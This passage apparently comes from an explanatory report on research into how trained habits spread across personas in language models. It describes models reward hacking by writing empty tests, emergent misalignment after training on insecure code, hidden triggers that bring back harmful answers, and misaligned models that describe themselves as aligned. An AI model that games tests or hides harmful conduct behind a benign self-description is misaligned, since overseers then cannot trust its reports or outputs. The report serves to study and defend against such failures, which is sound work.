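Here B(o; s) is the rate of the behaviour when a model trained under *s* answers under another prompt *o*. The sum runs over *n* other prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A high value means the behaviour appears mostly under the training prompt.

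After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under other prompts. The difference, called narrowness, is 16.6 percentage points, so the habit spread widely. Reward hacking trained under the same prompt spread completely, with rates of 69.0% and 69.5% and a narrowness of −0.5. But when they trained the goblin habit under three other prompts, it barely spread, with average rates of 63.8% and 0.4% and a narrowness of 63.4.

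A low narrowness can mean that a habit has spread, or that the model hardly learned it at all. In the second case, the rates might be 2% and 1%, and the narrowness would be only 1, so interpreting a low value requires both rates.

Zhao and colleagues tried to predict narrowness by measuring, before any of this training, how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They gave the model 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt and averaged its activations at the last point before the reply. The distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity between this average and the average with no added system prompt.

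Habits trained under prompts farther from the default were narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to roughly half and a third of the variation, respectively. Distance therefore helps identify which roles will confine a habit better, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it does not predict how far a particular habit will spread.

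These results give some support to both sides of the argument about separate roles. Habits learned in roles near the default Assistant usually spread to other roles, but habits learned in distant roles often stayed in those roles, even though all roles used the same weights. Lu and colleagues found that tutor, consultant and reviewer are among the roles near the default Assistant. A bad habit trained into one of these would probably spread further than one trained into a distant role such as a ghost, although Zhao and colleagues did not test those three roles.

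One of their 15 prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, under which the goblin habit had a narrowness of 61.9. This need not contradict what happened in ChatGPT, because narrowness is a difference in percentage points, whereas OpenAI reported a proportional increase. In the invented example above, the final rates are 20% and 0.2%, so the habit has a narrowness of 19.8 out of a possible 20. A habit can therefore be very narrow by this measure and still appear in many conversations when a product has as many users as ChatGPT.

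### Why some habits stay with a prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested which of a trained model's activations a habit depends on by replacing some of them with those of the untrained model given the same text. If the habit became less common, it had depended on the replaced activations. They compared replacing activations at the system prompt with replacing them at the tags just before the reply, which mark the start of an assistant message.

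Narrow habits depended more on the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on the assistant tags. In the Qwen model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, replacing one middle layer's activations at the tags reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%. The same tags come before the reply in every role, which helps explain why some habits spread.

A correlation across prompts can't prove that distance from the default causes narrowness, since distant prompts may also differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore moved a role closer to the default before training the habit. They gave the model the opening of the Nerdy prompt and trained it to imitate its own default responses to 8,000 passages of web text unrelated to the habits. For comparison, they also trained it to imitate another character, or trained an unrelated character, an "echo" of extinct societies,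 to imitate the amnesiac. The last three columns show the narrowness of habits they later trained under the Nerdy sentence.

| Preparatory training | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy mentor imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy mentor imitates an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
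| Echo imitates the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor to the default made all three habits spread more, as the hypothesis predicts. But distance doesn't fully explain the spread. The goblin habit stayed fairly narrow even after the distance had almost disappeared, and sycophancy also spread more after unrelated training of the echo, which barely changed the mentor's distance from the default.

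The order of training matters too. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt, then taught it again under one system prompt. After the first stage, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second stage raised this to 68.0%, although it didn't train the model under those prompts. Without the first stage, the same training left the rate under the other prompts at 0.4%. The earlier training apparently made the habit spread more easily between roles. The effect was smaller when the two stages taught different habits. For example, teaching the goblin habit first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy taught second from 20.7 to 7.4.

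This is awkward for companies because they usually train a model in many stages, and a role that was well separated in one version may not be in the next. But the evidence comes from two small models and short system prompts. Nobody has tested whether distance works the same way when an hour of conversation, rather than a system prompt, sets the role.

### Traits from characters in stories

A model can acquire habits from characters it has never been told to play. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two large models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, to write short stories about people. They then used ordinary conversations to test whether the default Assistant would behave like the characters, and if so, which ones.

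In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them (1.7%), a helpful character gives a friend good advice until the friend becomes insulting, and then slips in subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The test conversations covered situations that did not appear in the stories, such as a faulty circuit breaker, so the model had learned more than particular phrases.

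Preferences carried over as well. In another set of stories, a character always gives good help with spreadsheets and never mentions a preference, but the narration describes body language that suggests pleasure or distaste. When the researchers later asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, it chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories in which the character seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which the character seemed to dislike them.

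To compare how much different characters influence the Assistant, the researchers put two kinds in the same training set. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers chose these odd habits because a model was unlikely to learn them elsewhere. They also trained models with the bees and crows swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn. On average, the Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%.

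When a system prompt told the same trained model to be dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. The model had learned both habits and mostly kept each with the persona that resembled its source. Separation was again only partly successful, since the default Assistant still showed the dismissive character's habit about a tenth of the time. It was weaker when the characters were more alike. When both were polite and one gave help while the other asked for it, the rates were about 30% and 20%.

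Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, for example on a character's mug, and filled it with either an elite university or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%. Nobody had trained the Assistant to see itself as a Yale graduate, so a company may find it hard to guess which characters its model resembles.

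These stories are artificial, and many repeat the same pattern, which makes that pattern easier to learn. When the stories were mixed with other training text, some simple habits survived, but in a base model the difference between rival characters became much weaker. Still, the experiments suggest that a story about a kind teacher who inflates grades could affect the student's tutor more than a story about a cruel teacher who does the same.

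### Spread to other topics and traits

A company could try to limit the spread by training more gently, with smaller or more restricted changes to the weights. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this for spread between topics. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. They described the relationship as

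Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where *p* is the rate of the behaviour and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1). The slope β shows how quickly the behaviour rises on other topics as the model learns it on the trained one.

Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. For one 14-billion-parameter model, it differed by at most 0.13 across the settings tested. Gentler training therefore reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour. Training only the last three layers worked better for unsafe advice, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. But it did not help with sycophancy, which appeared on other topics about as often as on the trained one. If roles behave like topics, a company that accidentally trains its companion to flatter users should not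 expect its tutor to be unaffected.

When a company trains one trait, other traits may also change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, changed 24 traits one at a time through prompts, examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured all the others. On average, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one. Some changes were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

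These side effects were hard to predict. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the effects of fine-tuning, its predictions correlated with the results at about 0.35 at most. The effects of fine-tuning other models on the same trait were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. A company is therefore better off training a trial version and testing it in every role than trying to predict the effects by reasoning.

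### Training a habit to stay in its role

Zhao and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, *persona-preserving regularization*. While a model learns a new behaviour under one prompt, a penalty discourages any change in its responses under the default prompt. Training minimises

L = L_task + KL(f₀ ‖ f_θ),

where L_task is the model's error on the new task, f₀ is the original model and f_θ is the model in training. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. Here it compares their responses under the default prompt only. This nearly turns the test for separation into a training target, since the test also compares an old and a new version of a model on identical text.

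It worked well on behaviours that otherwise spread to other prompts. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared after training under "You are a helpful assistant", first under that prompt and then on average under the others.

| Model and behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
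| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but the habits also became rarer under prompts that weren't used in training. This fits the idea that habits spread between roles through a shared default persona. The habits still appeared to some extent under these prompts, especially reward hacking in Llama.

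Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could write its own function for testing its solution, and an empty test earned the same reward as a correct answer. The table gives the range of results under four test prompts, one of which told the model not to exploit the reward.

| Training | Reward hacking | Correct solutions |
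|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3% to 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8% to 54.7% | 43.3% to 45.4% |
| Penalty for any change under the training prompt | 0% | 38.9% to 42.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.3% to 45.1% | 37.8% to 40.0% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0% to 0.2% | 42.7% to 45.1% |

After ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole 53.6% of the time even when the prompt forbade it, so a new instruction did not undo the effect of training. Persona-preserving regularization cut the rate to at most 0.2% under every prompt. The usual penalty, applied under the training prompt, also eliminated reward hacking, but the model solved fewer problems.

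The difference in correct solutions is less certain than the difference in reward hacking, because each method's scores varied by several points between repeated runs and ordinary reinforcement learning improved the scores by only a few points.

The reward hacking disappeared under the training prompt too, so the result also doesn't show a habit being kept in its role. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the loophole, so there was no habit to reward. In the earlier experiments, every training example demonstrated the behaviour, and the model learned it despite the penalty. A company could therefore use the method to prevent some accidental habits, but if its examples teach a companion to flatter people, the penalty would at best confine the flattery to the companion role.

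### Habits that return

In *inoculation prompting*, which did poorly in that comparison, the company trains the model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction. The company leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen this association with an invented marker. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining that AI systems behave badly only when the marker is present, and then on risky advice with the marker in the system prompt. Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Harmless features of the same training examples, such as answering in German, still appeared without the marker. But so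 did the bad behaviour when a prompt resembled those used in training, and the method did not work reliably in a smaller model or a larger one. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well as this method.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks after several other attempts to suppress bad behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to their ordinary test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

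In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary conversations and examples of insecure computer code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. A system prompt that asked for answers as a piece of code raised the rate to 25.0%. The prompt resembled the training examples but did not ask for anything harmful.

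Where a trained habit appears therefore depends on which situations the model treats as similar, and these may not match the roles a company has defined. Suppose a model has learned to flatter upset users in its role as a companion. As a tutor, it might grade fairly in every routine test and then flatter a student who mentions her parents' divorce, because the conversation now resembles its companion training. To catch this, testers would have to give the tutor the kinds of messages that the companion was trained on.

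### Separate adapters

A company can avoid changing the shared weights at all by training a separate *adapter* for each role. An adapter is a relatively small set of numbers that the software adds to the model's weights when it needs them. In the common type called LoRA, the weights for role *k* are

W_k = W₀ + c · B_k · A_k,

where W₀ is a table of original weights that never changes, A_k and B_k are two much smaller tables, and *c* is a scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 needs only 2 × 32 × 4,000 = 256,000 numbers for it, or 1.6% as many.

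The advantage over shared training is easy to state mathematically. Let *g* be the gradient for a role, the direction in which its error rises fastest as the weights change. A small training step for the companion, of size η, changes the tutor's error by about

−η · (g_tutor · g_companion).

Training the companion also improves the tutor if their gradients point in similar directions, and makes the tutor worse if they point in opposite directions. Separate adapters eliminate this effect because training the companion doesn't change any weight the tutor uses. None of the methods that share weights can guarantee this.

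*WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested separate adapters for the planning, searching and writing stages of a research task. These are skills rather than relational roles, but the interference is similar. When a single adapter as large as the three combined learned the skills in sequence, later training erased 49.2% of its gains in writing. The separate adapters kept their skills. On eight research benchmarks, the model averaged 45.5% when it switched between adapters in a fixed order, compared with 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights.

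Merging the adapters into one set of weights lost much of the benefit, and the best merged version averaged 35.7%. A company therefore has to keep the adapters separate and switch between them. Switching takes extra computation because the model has to reprocess the retained conversation with the new weights.

Adapters can also hold personas. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained adapters for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough answers, and for two styles of tutoring. A small program called a router chose an adapter, or a combination, based on what the user had written. A judge model compared these answers with those of a model given the same personas as prompts, and the adapters won 61.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The adapters did not significantly lower scores on four general tests.

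The weak point is choosing the adapter. The router chose correctly for 222 of 247 requests that combined two preferences, and an adapter that already matched a student's preferred style could do better than the router. In a product with several relational roles, a similar router might load the companion adapter when an upset student wants a grade. Shen and colleagues measured how well answers suited the user's preferences, so their results don't show whether switching to the companion adapter would change the grade.

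Even a correct choice leaves the earlier conversation in the context, and some of the earlier computation may remain too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an adapter that becomes active only partway through a conversation, so that the model can reuse stored results from the earlier text. This takes much less computation than processing the text again, but the new persona then works from activations that the model computed without the adapter. For the cleanest separation, a company would have to load the tutor's adapter and start a new chat.

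Using a separate full model for each role, like using separate adapters, keeps training in one role from changing the others. It takes more storage, because each model has its own complete set of weights, whereas adapters can share a single original. Copies of the same model also start with the same habits, as adapters do. A model from another developer doesn't share those starting weights, but it may have learned similar habits from similar text.

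Separate adapters also keep corrections from spreading between roles. If the company retrains the tutor's adapter to stop it agreeing with false claims, the company must either make and test the same correction for every other role or change the original model and check that each adapter still works with it.

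## What different personas share in the weights

Even separate adapters all modify the same original model. The personas could be separable components of that model, so that a company could repair or delete one without changing the others. Or they could be different uses of the same machinery, as an actor uses the same voice and memory for every part she plays. In that case, changing one persona would tend to change others too.

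### Looking for components

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, argue for components. They ran examples of a persona's answers through a model and scored each weight as

S_ij = |w_ij| · A_j,

where w_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and A_j is the average size of that input while the model processes the examples. A weight scores high if it is large and the persona's examples make heavy use of its input. For each output, the researchers kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. Software can switch from one persona's list of weights, called a mask, to another's without any training.

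The masks brought out personas better than prompts did. On a test of whether Llama 3 8B gives answers that fit a power-seeking persona, prompting scored 45.5%, the best mask 60.5% and fine-tuning 69.5%.

But the masks for different personas were nearly identical. Ye and colleagues compared masks for the Myers–Briggs personality types, which are built from four pairs of opposites. In Llama 2 13B, the masks for introverts and extraverts differed by an average of 1.34%, and those for two of the other pairs by less than 0.8%. At a middle layer, the activations of two neighbouring types had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but only 0.44 with those of the original model. Pruning had therefore changed the model far more than the choice of persona did, and attempts to switch between those two types failed. This looks more like one network with a few adjustable parts than a set of separate components.

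### Emergent misalignment

Another way to look for components is to change a model in one setting and see what happens in others. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

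As a control, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself can't explain the effect. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the code's author, who was helping a teacher in one and sabotaging an unsuspecting user in the other.

### A change of character

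*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this control. In this account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting what different people would write. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each further training example then makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the answer in that example.

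One can think of this roughly as updating a probability:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) · P(example | character).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99% chance of being honest and a 1% chance of being malicious. An honest assistant slips a security hole into someone's code 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. But if the user asked for insecure code to show a class, an honest assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one, and the probability would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

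They doubt that training is literally this calculation, since it also creates some new features. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. Still, the account predicts that if fine-tuning only selects a different character for the Assistant, the model should be able to play its other characters as well as it did before.

One of their experiments complicates this picture. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide its task, which was to calculate the odds of a dice roll if the coin landed heads or work out how to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations with different tasks, the model favored the side that led to the pleasant task, even when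 that side was tails. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model gave each side about 50% in most variations.

Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one explanation, in which the Assistant's traits have become more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps including what it writes as other personas. The model may also have preferences of its own, or may have learned to predict that events turn out as the Assistant would want. Under all three explanations, training one character affected text the model wrote in another voice.

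### Damage to the repertoire

Fine-tuning might also harm a model's general ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the distinctions a model uses to keep characters apart can deteriorate. If so, the damage should appear even when a user asks the misaligned model to play a quite different character.

Costa and Vicente tested this in four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. They compared each original model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered a 30-item questionnaire about morality as 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Every person answered every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, which gave about 30,000 answers per version. They also gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire,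 and the table shows some of the results.

| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at either end of the scale, morality | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Answers at either end of the scale, personality | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Repeated answers at least four points apart, out of 3,000 sets | 0 | 2 | 109 |

After the models were trained on insecure code, their characters' answers became more extreme and less consistent. A tour guide who had slightly agreed with a statement might now strongly agree, or strongly agree in one run and strongly disagree in the next. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as 1 divided by the average spread of repeated answers. Across the four models, consistency fell by an average of 75%, so the spread became about four times as wide.

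A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. None of the models did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4o also made no mistakes in 300 attempts at looking up a number in a table and replying in the questionnaire's format.

When given no persona, most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness. The original models rated care and fairness low when Costa and Vicente told them to play toxic characters, so a simple switch to a villain would not produce these high ratings.

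However, "collapse" may be too strong a word. The average answers of different characters moved farther apart after training on insecure code, so the characters did not merge into one. Consistency also fell by 60% on average after training on *secure* code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning of any kind. This may matter more for ordinary roles, because a company that fine-tunes a harmless companion could make the same model's tutor less consistent.

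That worry applies more to some kinds of training than others. Qwen3-235B's coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code, so this training was unusually damaging. GPT-4o stayed coherent but still became less consistent.

Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 personas and calculated the *participation ratio*,

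PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation between personas along one direction. If four directions have a variation of 4 each, the ratio is 16² / 64 = 4. If one has 13 and the others have 1 each, it is 16² / 172, or about 1.5. A low ratio means that the personas differ in fewer ways. If training moved every persona equally far toward villainy, the ratio would stay the same.

After training on insecure code, the ratio at the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. That drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. Each kind of training was run only once, so the internal evidence for collapse is much weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

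The two accounts are compatible, because a model can change its default character and also lose some skill at playing others. Both imply that personas share something. In Marks and colleagues' account, they share the Assistant, which answers on every topic, and in Costa and Vicente's, the mechanisms for playing any character.

### A shared core

Nadaf used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to test whether one shared structure causes emergent misalignment. The model processed the same text twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code, and kept the four directions that best captured the difference in each area.

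In the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space, two random sets of four directions overlap by an average of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, where 1 means that they span the same subspace. The sets from the four areas overlapped by an average of 0.513, 657 times as much. The directions they share form a "core", 82% of which lay outside a similar core for writing style, so the difference was not only one of tone.

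An overlap shows only that the core exists, so Nadaf also tried removing it and adding it. To remove it, Nadaf set the activations to zero along the core's directions. For comparison, Nadaf removed the same number of random directions and, separately, made an addition of the same size along random directions.

| What Nadaf did | Effect with the core | Effect with random directions |
|---|---|---|
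| Removed the directions throughout harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% of answers still misaligned |
| Removed them only after fine-tuning, as the model answered | Removed 36% of the misalignment | No reduction |
| Added them to the original model, at the highest usable strength | Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misaligned answers |

Nadaf extracted the core before any harmful training. The model therefore already had a representation that could produce a bad character, and the fine-tuning didn't have to build one from nothing.

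Three attempts to edit the core out of the weights after harmful training failed. In one, the same push as before brought the misalignment back, even though about 97% of the direction that caused it lay inside the space Nadaf had just cleared. All three attempts used the same method to locate the core, so a better method might still succeed.

Another experiment suggests that the Assistant's misbehaviour and legitimate fiction depend on some of the same weight directions. Nadaf prevented harmful fine-tuning from changing a small set of directions that three misaligned models had in common. This reduced misalignment slightly, with borderline statistical significance. When a prompt asked for a bad character, it also cut the model's preference for a convincing portrayal from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale. Protecting random directions instead left that preference at 9.56. A company that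 protected its tutor in this way might leave its storytelling role unable to write a convincing villain.

The 0.0% in the table needs a similar caveat. With the core removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf can't tell whether the removal took away a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent any bad character.

Another reason for caution is that Nadaf found the reverse of Betley and colleagues' result when repeating the original comparison on this model. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the same code for a security course led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf also compared a reckless speaker with a cautious one in all four areas, so the areas differ in topic but not in character. The core therefore shows that the model represents recklessness in much the same way in medicine and in code,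 but not how much a tutor and a companion have in common.

### Features, villains and web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared internal features in four open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to break a model's rules, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and identity as an assistant.

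To find out which of these features matter, the researchers picked 126 whose descriptions looked relevant and amplified them one at a time in models trained on good advice. About a fifth produced coherent but misaligned answers. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that normally responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Amplifying it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the three smaller models, amplifying random features from the same pool produced average best misalignment rates of 0.2% or less.

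Amplifying a feature related to the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. But when Vetter and colleagues suppressed the feature that best induced misalignment, the misalignment didn't always go away. Different features produced different kinds of harm. In Gemma 2 9B, one led the model to say the whole world should worship it, while another led it to lecture on how men and women should behave. Misalignment in these models evidently has several sources, so deleting a single "evil" feature would not reliably prevent it.

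Vetter and colleagues then tried to find where the features came from. The models' training data is not public, so they searched a million web pages for text that activated the features. The top results included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If such text had taught the models these personas, more of it might bring out the personas again.

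Fine-tuning on tidied versions of the human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these produced misaligned answers up to about 11% of the time, with far less incoherence, even when the pages came from a search based on a different model's features. Questions and answers based on random pages had a weaker effect, so the villainous content mattered too.

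Training a model on examples in which the assistant answers like a villain may turn the Assistant into one, even if training on text about a villain doesn't. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role. But they could not separate the effects of the question-and-answer format from those of machine-written style, because the synthetic examples had both.

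### One villain or several?

If harmful training selects a single new character, that character should be recognisable in everything the model does, including how it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each resulting model whether a description of a clearly aligned AI system or a clearly misaligned one fitted it better. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 questions and counted how often at least one of the ten was harmful.

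| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Harmful security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Harmful legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six models behaved harmfully, but only three described themselves as harmful. The other three, which Weckauff and colleagues call "inverted" personas, identified with the aligned system every time.

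The same split appeared when each model had to pick out its own answer from a pair. The model trained on risky financial advice recognised 99% of its very harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. An early test with Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

A preliminary analysis of the activations may explain how this is possible. The direction associated with harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the direction associated with describing oneself as harmful, so training can change one without changing the other. Classifiers trained on one model's activations also worked well on the others. The six models seem to share representations of harmful behaviour and harmful self-description but combine them differently.

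This result counts against the idea that emergent misalignment always produces the same villainous persona. It less clearly counts against Marks and colleagues' theory, since fiction has many characters who do harm and think well of themselves. But a theory that fits either result is hard to refute, and theirs would be more useful if it predicted which training data leads to which character.

The split also matters for checking whether a role has gone wrong. Asking a tutor whether it flatters students might work if flattery had become part of how it describes itself. But a tutor that resembled the model trained on insecure code would deny flattering students while continuing to do it.

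### Deleting one persona

If personas were separable components, it should be possible to delete one and keep the rest. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly in *LLM Persona Unlearning*. They tried to change the weights of six models so that no instruction could bring out a chosen persona, while leaving each model able to describe it. The five targets were sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), impolite, apathetic and evil personas. Each had a desirable counterpart, such as an honest and supportive persona for the sycophantic one.

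They first tried existing methods for making a model forget facts or texts, which often failed. One made a model worse at reproducing its earlier rude answers, but the model was still rude in new ways. Two others broke that model, although they appeared to make it much politer. The judge could assess only 19 of its 250 answers in one case and 3 in the other.

Their own method, PACE, trains the model on pairs of prompts that ask the same question. One prompt requests the unwanted persona and the other requests its counterpart. PACE minimises

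max(0, s_t − s_c + m) + λ · (1 − cos(h_t, h_c)).

Here s_t and s_c are the positions along the persona vector under the unwanted persona's prompt and the counterpart's prompt. The first part of the formula pushes s_t down until it is below s_c by a margin *m*. If s_t is 8, s_c is 3 and *m* is 1, the penalty is 6, and it falls to zero once s_t reaches 2. The second part pulls h_t toward h_c, which are the activations without the persona vector, so that the model has a sensible answer to replace the one it has lost. λ sets the balance between the two parts.

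The table shows the results for sycophancy in three models, before and after the change. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids flattery when told to flatter | Honest and supportive when told to be | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 → 100.0 | 71.9 → 71.1 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5 → 79.6 | 81.0 → 81.8 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.2 → 77.9 | 80.7 → 80.0 | 74.0 → 71.6 |

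After this training, Llama no longer flattered a user who wanted a variable-rate mortgage but warned of the risks, even though its system prompt required flattery. In all three models, the honest persona remained almost unchanged and general ability declined modestly. This is the best evidence here that training can remove one persona and leave another mostly intact.

This is still only partial evidence for separate components. PACE deliberately pulls the model toward the persona that survived, so its survival is almost built into the method. Li and colleagues say that unlearning should also preserve unrelated personas, but their main scores don't measure whether it does. A model that lost its ability to flatter might also have become a colder companion or a less convincing salesman in a play, and these scores would not show it.

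The deletion was not complete either. When another model rewrote the request up to five times to get around the change, Llama's score for avoiding flattery fell from 99.5 to 75.5 and its score for avoiding invented facts from 90.5 to 70.5. Its politeness score stayed at 100. Li and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning would bring the personas back. Nadaf's failed edits make that test important, because a persona can disappear from ordinary answers while the model remains as easy to push back into it as before.

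### From villains to tutors

Almost all of this evidence concerns bad characters, which are convenient to study because a judge can easily recognise them. But they may be unusual, because developers train models against harmful behaviour in every role, which could give a model a general representation of badness that applies to all topics. The model may not have a comparable representation of the difference between a tutor and an adviser. Experiments on bad characters could therefore exaggerate how much ordinary roles affect one another.

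They could also understate how much tutors, reviewers and consultants share, since these roles are close together on Lu and colleagues' map and probably have more in common with one another than with a villain. A fault in what these roles share could be harder to notice, because a slightly generous grade stands out less than praise for a dictator.

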